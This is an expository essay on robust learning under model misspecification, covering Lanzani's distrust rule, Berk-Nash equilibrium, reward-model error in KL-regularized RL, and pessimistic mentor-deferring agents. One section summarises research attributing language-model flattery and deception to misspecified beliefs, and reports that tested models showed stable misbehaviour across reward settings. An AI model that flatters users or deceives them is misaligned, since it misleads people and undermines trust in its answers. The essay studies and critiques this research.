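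To calculate its distrust, the agent has to find the best alternative, a bias of 0.6. An obvious objection is that it should then follow that alternative and bet on heads, instead of using it only to decide how far to distrust its two models. Lanzani replies that some people accept a loss in order to use a simpler model. This reply is weak for a coin but more convincing for an economy, where an analyst may see that a flexible statistical description fits better but be unable to plan with it. Lanzani also shows that the alternatives don't have to include the truth. His main guarantee still holds if, whenever the agent's models are wrong, some alternative is closer to the truth than any of them.

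### Safety and consistency

Lanzani judges such rules by two standards. A rule is *safe* if the agent's long-run average payoff is never much below what it could guarantee against every possible outcome. It is *consistent* if this average is close to that of the best action when one of the models is almost right. The table applies three rules to the coin, with the same two models. $\mathrm{LLR}$ is the log-likelihood ratio before dividing by $t$, and the results are calculated for this example.

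| Distrust after $t$ tosses | True bias 0.6 | True bias 0.41 |
|---|---|---|
| $\mathrm{LLR}/t^{3/2}$ (lenient) | bets on tails, loses 0.20 | bets on tails, earns 0.18 |
| $\mathrm{LLR}/(0.1\,t)$ | abstains, earns 0 | bets on tails, earns 0.18 |
| $\mathrm{LLR}/\sqrt{t}$ (demanding) | abstains, earns 0 | abstains in the end, earns 0 |

The lenient agent attributes any mismatch between its model and the data to chance, and it isn't safe. The demanding agent trusts its model less and less as an error of one percentage point persists, and after about four million tosses it gives up a good bet.

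Lanzani proves that for any tolerance there is a value of $c$ that makes the middle rule both safe and consistent, provided that a technical condition holds and the same model fits best whichever action the agent takes. He also proves that in some problems, including this coin, no rule whose distrust grows systematically faster or slower than the average log-likelihood ratio can be both. He says the two standards single out his rule, but the proof excludes only those faster and slower rules, and not, for instance, one that uses the square of the average.

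Choosing $c$ is harder than it appears from the table. With $c = 0.1$ the agent avoids the loss at a bias of 0.6, but at 0.54 its distrust reaches only 0.398, which is too low to stop it betting on tails and losing 0.08 per round. Lowering $c$ to 0.05 removes all such losses. But if the true bias is 0.3, an agent with $c = 0.05$ also abstains, although tails would earn 0.4 per round, twice what its model predicts. It abstains because the log-likelihood ratio measures how wrong the model is, regardless of whether the error hurts or helps the agent. Lanzani acknowledges that no single $c$ works for every problem.

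### Where behaviour settles

In the coin example the agent sees the same tosses whatever it does. Usually an agent's actions affect what it observes, so it can keep a wrong model because it never collects the data that would expose the error. Economists describe the resulting steady states with *Berk-Nash equilibrium*, which Esponda and Pouzo introduced in 2016. An action is a Berk-Nash equilibrium if it is the best choice under the models that best fit the data this action produces.

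In one of Lanzani's examples, a worker can earn 1 or 2 units of income. The average tax rate is 25% on the lower income and 50% on the higher, and the effort of earning more reduces the worker's payoff by 0.4. The lower income is better, with an average payoff of 0.75 against 0.60. But the worker believes the tax is flat. After paying 50% on the higher income, the worker concludes that the lower one would leave only 0.5, and keeps working too hard.

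Lanzani proves the following about any action the agent might eventually take for good:

- If the models are right about the results of that action, and distrust fades when they fit, the action is optimal under a belief consistent with everything the agent sees. The belief may still be wrong about other actions. Economists call this a *self-confirming equilibrium*.
- If the models are wrong and the agent is lenient, the action is a Berk-Nash equilibrium.
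- If the models are wrong and the agent is demanding, the action has the best worst case over all outcomes that the models don't rule out.
- With the intermediate rule, the action is the best robust choice under the best-fitting models. The distrust equals their relative entropy from the truth, divided by $c$.

In the worker's models, random variation in the tax rate has a variance of 2, but the true variance is 1, which gives a relative entropy of 0.097. With distrust $1/\theta$, the higher income is worth $0.6 - 4/\theta$ and the lower one $0.5 - 1/\theta$, so the worker stops overworking once $c$ is below about 2.9. Lanzani states $c = 10$ but calculates with a distrust of 1, which would require a $c$ of about 0.1. At $c = 10$, the worker would keep the higher income.

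All of the worker's distrust comes from the mistake about random variation. If the worker had the correct variance, the assumption of a flat 50% tax would predict every bill on the higher income perfectly. The worker would then have no distrust and would overwork for ever, because a rule based on fit can't detect an error about actions the agent doesn't take.

Distrust can also make a bias worse. A buyer who overlooks that sellers ask more for better goods bids too little. The buyer's model then predicts poorly, so the buyer comes to distrust it. Only bidding nothing has a certain payoff, so this distrust makes trading even less attractive.

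Lanzani knows of no experiment designed to test whether people behave like his agents. The closest evidence he cites is a study by Esponda and colleagues in which people with a wrong model had 200 rounds to learn. Participants' choices ended up between what would be best if their model were right and what would be best if all outcomes were equally likely, so they seem to have relied on the model less without giving it up.

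### Cycles of trust and caution

An agent may never settle on one action. Suppose the bettor sees the coin only when it bets, and its models perfectly predict the result of abstaining. After some losing bets, it distrusts its models more and abstains. The rounds in which it abstains contain no information about the coin, but they lower the average misfit until the agent trusts its models enough to bet again.

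If the agent bets in a share $\alpha$ of rounds, its distrust is $0.0811\,\alpha/c$. Its distrust moves back and forth around 0.405, where it is indifferent between betting and abstaining, so $\alpha = 5c$. With $c = 0.1$ it bets half the time. Each bet loses 0.2, so its average loss over all rounds is exactly $c$, for any $c$ below 0.2.

Lanzani applies the same mechanism to a central bank whose models omit that an aggressive policy makes inflation more variable. The models fit the results of a conservative policy well, so the bank gains confidence in them and turns aggressive. Inflation then varies more than the models predict, and the bank becomes cautious again. Lanzani proves that for small enough $c$ neither policy can last. He also argues that the bank has little reason to break the cycle, because it is nearly indifferent between the policies. But it is indifferent only by its own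 valuation, and an agent can be indifferent in that sense while still losing, as the bettor does at $c$ per round.

### Limits of the guarantee

The worker's problem fails the condition that one model fits best whatever the agent does, because a flat tax of 25% fits one income and 50% fits the other. Ordinary bandit problems, in which pulling one arm reveals nothing about the others, fail it too. Lanzani's agent is *myopic*, meaning it considers only the current round's payoff, so it never accepts a small loss now to learn something that would be useful later. He doesn't expect such an agent to find the best arm.

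The environment must also stay the same. Suppose the coin has a bias of 0.4 for 10,000 tosses and 0.6 from then on. With $c = 0.1$, the agent's distrust reaches 0.405 only after about 24,000 further tosses, because the model fit the first 10,000 well and they keep the average misfit low. By then the agent has lost about 4,800 units, whereas an agent that faced the 0.6 coin from the start would have begun abstaining early. Averaging over a recent window would shorten the delay but leave the agent less data for detecting small errors.

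### Berk-Nash reasoning about AI systems

*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same theory to explain why language models flatter users, invent facts and deceive. It treats the language model as an agent that learns from feedback, but whose candidate models of the world are all too simple to be correct. For example, an assistant that can't distinguish approval from accuracy agrees with a mistaken user, receives approval, takes this as evidence that it was right, and agrees again.

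Their main tool covers cycles as well as steady states. It starts from all possible actions and repeatedly removes those that aren't the best choice under any belief the agent could learn from the remaining actions, until no more can be removed. The actions left are called *Berk-Nash rationalisable*. Esponda and Pouzo proved that, under suitable conditions, a Bayesian learner's long-run behaviour consists only of such actions. For Lanzani's original coin, the data favour the 0.4 model whatever the agent does, so the only action left is betting on tails, the worst of the three options.

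Xu and colleagues propose calling an agent safe only if all its rationalisable actions are acceptable. They conclude that flattery can become permanent or alternate with better behaviour, depending on the rewards, and that some deception persists whatever the real risks. If every model the agent can represent understates the danger of deceiving, experience can't correct the error. They therefore recommend changing what the agent can believe instead of only adjusting its rewards.

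They tested their predictions on six language models: Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, Qwen3-235B-A22B, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 Nano. They report that safe behaviour appeared only in narrow ranges of the reward settings, surrounded by large regions of stable misbehaviour. According to them, this rules out explanations in which the system has a correct model of the world.

That conclusion is too strong. A language model may also respond weakly to stated rewards out of a habit fixed in training, without any belief about the consequences. The theorem assumes a learner that keeps updating its beliefs and choosing the best action given them, whereas a deployed model with fixed weights adapts only within a conversation. The proposed remedy works when the designer knows which belief is missing. Adding a bias of 0.6 to the bettor's models would solve its problem, but an agent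 smaller than its world will always lack some hypotheses.

Better feedback helps even if nobody knows which belief is wrong. In *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, Formenti (2026) studies games between players who fear that their models are wrong and proves that more informative feedback leaves fewer combinations of actions that can persist. Greater aversion to uncertainty has no such consistent effect.

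### Caution that depends on the agent's uncertainty

In *Quantifying Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty*, Ganguly and Křetínský (2026) reduce an agent's caution as it learns which of several known types of environment it is in. The agent holds a belief $b$ over the types, averages their predictions, and guards against every distribution within a distance $\beta H(b)$ of that average. Here $H(b)$ is the entropy of the belief and $\beta$ is a constant, not the weight on the policy penalty. An agent that can't tell the types apart is very cautious, and one that is sure simply maximises expected reward.

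They use *Wasserstein distance*, which measures how much probability has to move and how far. Unlike relative entropy, it lets the adversary reach outcomes that the reference model rules out. In one example, the plan has a value of 57.5 under the reference model, which assigns zero probability to a catastrophe. With a limit of 0.25 on the distance, the plan's worst-case value is −345 under Wasserstein distance but only −3.4 under relative entropy.

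Ganguly and Křetínský's agent plans over many steps and takes future learning into account. They prove that its value lies between that of an agent whose caution never shrinks and that of an agent that will be told the type. If the agent keeps seeing data that distinguish the types, the value it loses through caution falls roughly in proportion to $(\ln t)/t$.

Ganguly and Křetínský's worked example is less convincing. An agent can sprint across a bridge, which subtracts 1 from its reward, or crawl, which subtracts 20. Crossing adds 100 and falling subtracts 1,000. Sprinting succeeds in benign conditions and fails in hostile ones, while crawling always succeeds. The agent crawls until it is 98.3% sure that conditions are benign. But an agent that maximises expected reward switches to sprinting at the same confidence $\alpha$, where $-1001 + 1100\alpha = 80$. The robust adjustment lowers the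 value of both actions equally at that point, so it doesn't affect the choice. Ganguly and Křetínský note that the threshold doesn't depend on β in this example. They haven't yet tested the method at scale.

The guarantees assume that the true type is on the list. If it isn't, the belief can still concentrate on whichever type fits best, and the caution disappears, because entropy measures only the agent's doubt about which listed type is true, not its doubt about whether the list includes the true one. On Lanzani's coin, the entropy is practically zero after a hundred tosses, so this agent would bet on tails with full confidence.

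### The policy penalty with a wrong reward model

A language-model developer who keeps collecting feedback faces a similar problem if no reward model under consideration can represent the true reward. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*, calculate how much such an error costs an agent with a policy penalty. They assume that the best available reward model is wrong by at most ζ for every prompt and response, with rewards between 0 and 1. Over $T$ rounds, the total shortfall from the best policy is then at most of the order of

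$$\frac{1}{\beta}\big( d \ln T + T\zeta^2 \big),$$

where β is the price of the policy penalty and $d$ measures how hard the reward is to learn. (Their η is $1/\beta$.) The first term is the cost of learning and grows slowly. The second grows with every round, because more data can't remove the error.

For small errors in the reward model, the shortfall grows with roughly the square of the error because it equals $\beta D(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$, which is approximately quadratic in small departures of the agent's policy $\pi$ from the optimal policy $\pi^*$. Suppose two responses are equally good and equally likely under the reference policy, but the reward model overrates one by 0.1 and underrates the other by 0.1. At β = 1, the agent gives the overrated response 55% of the time, and the shortfall is about 0.005 per round, or 5,000 over a million rounds. Doubling the error would make the shortfall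 about four times as large.

This shortfall includes the policy penalty, so it isn't purely a loss of true reward. The bound also depends on the largest error anywhere. If a reward model gives a worthless response the highest possible score, ζ is 1 and the bound allows a large loss in every round. For tasks with $H$ steps, the persistent term becomes $H^3 T \zeta^2/\beta$, so doubling $H$ multiplies it by eight. Hong and colleagues leave open whether this dependence on $H$ can be improved, and they don't cover heavy-tailed errors.

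Their algorithms encourage the agent to try actions it has little information about, whereas a cautious algorithm would discourage them. They add a bonus to the estimated reward of those actions so that the agent tries them and learns. The bonus includes ζ, which the designer has to know or search for. This works well when a bad trial loses only one round's reward, but an agent that might cause irreversible harm can't learn that way.

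### Leaving exploration to a mentor

In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter proposed an agent that holds a Bayesian belief over many models of its environment. At each step, it selects the most probable models until their combined probability passes a chosen threshold, then follows the policy with the highest worst-case value over that set. This pessimism makes the agent explore too little, so it can instead let a mentor, such as a trusted person, choose the action.

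Suppose two models agree about everything the agent has seen, but in one of them an untried action causes a disaster. The agent's observations haven't changed the models' relative weights, which are still, say, 99 to 1 in favour of the harmless one. If those are the only two models left, an agent with a threshold above 99% keeps the disastrous one in its set and avoids the action. Cohen and Hutter prove that, given an assumption about the set of models, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will, with high probability, not cause any event of a kind that has never happened before, and the designer doesn't have to list those events.

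They also prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, while the chance that it defers falls to zero. It can therefore learn from the mentor's actions without taking the risks of exploring for itself. But a very pessimistic agent may never try a harmless improvement that the mentor hasn't shown it.

The proofs assume that the true environment is among the agent's models. With only the two wrong models of the coin, this agent would soon drop the 0.9 model and bet on tails. It would see no reason to defer to a mentor who always abstains, because it expects to earn 0.2 per round by betting.

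### Planning ahead when distrust can change

An agent like Lanzani's faces a further difficulty if it looks ahead. Suppose the bettor is almost certain of the 0.4 model and currently has little distrust. It would regard a long run of heads as bad luck, but it knows that such a run would raise its distrust and make it stop betting. It would therefore pay now to prevent its later self from stopping. This is dynamic inconsistency again, this time caused by a change in distrust.

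Lanzani names two ways to deal with this inconsistency. The modeller can impose the same kind of step-by-step recursion that keeps other robust agents consistent, or let the agent predict its own later behaviour and plan around it. He leaves a full analysis to future work, but reports that in an extension of his article to patient agents, his rule is consistent in bandit problems if the agent is patient enough.

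An earlier theory, in Hansen and Sargent's *Recursive Robust Estimation and Control without Commitment* (2007), does combine long horizons, learning and fear of misspecification. Its agent maximises discounted reward while learning about things it can't observe directly. It uses one relative-entropy penalty for errors within each model and another for errors in the weights it gives the models. But as Lanzani points out, neither penalty depends on how well the models have fitted the data. So, like any agent with a fixed θ, it is too trusting with one coin or too cautious with another. Infra-Bayesian learning also covers long horizons, but it gives no guarantee if every hypothesis is false.

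Even when the agent sets θ from the evidence, the horizon still matters, because the feared shift for lasting harm is still $1/(\theta(1-\gamma))$ standard deviations. With a misfit of 0.0001 per observation and $c = 0.1$, distrust ($1/\theta$) is only 0.001, but at γ = 0.9999 the feared shift is 10 standard deviations. Lanzani's results allow $c$ to depend on the problem, so a designer could raise it in proportion to $1/(1-\gamma)$, but like rescaling θ, this would make the agent less cautious about temporary harm.
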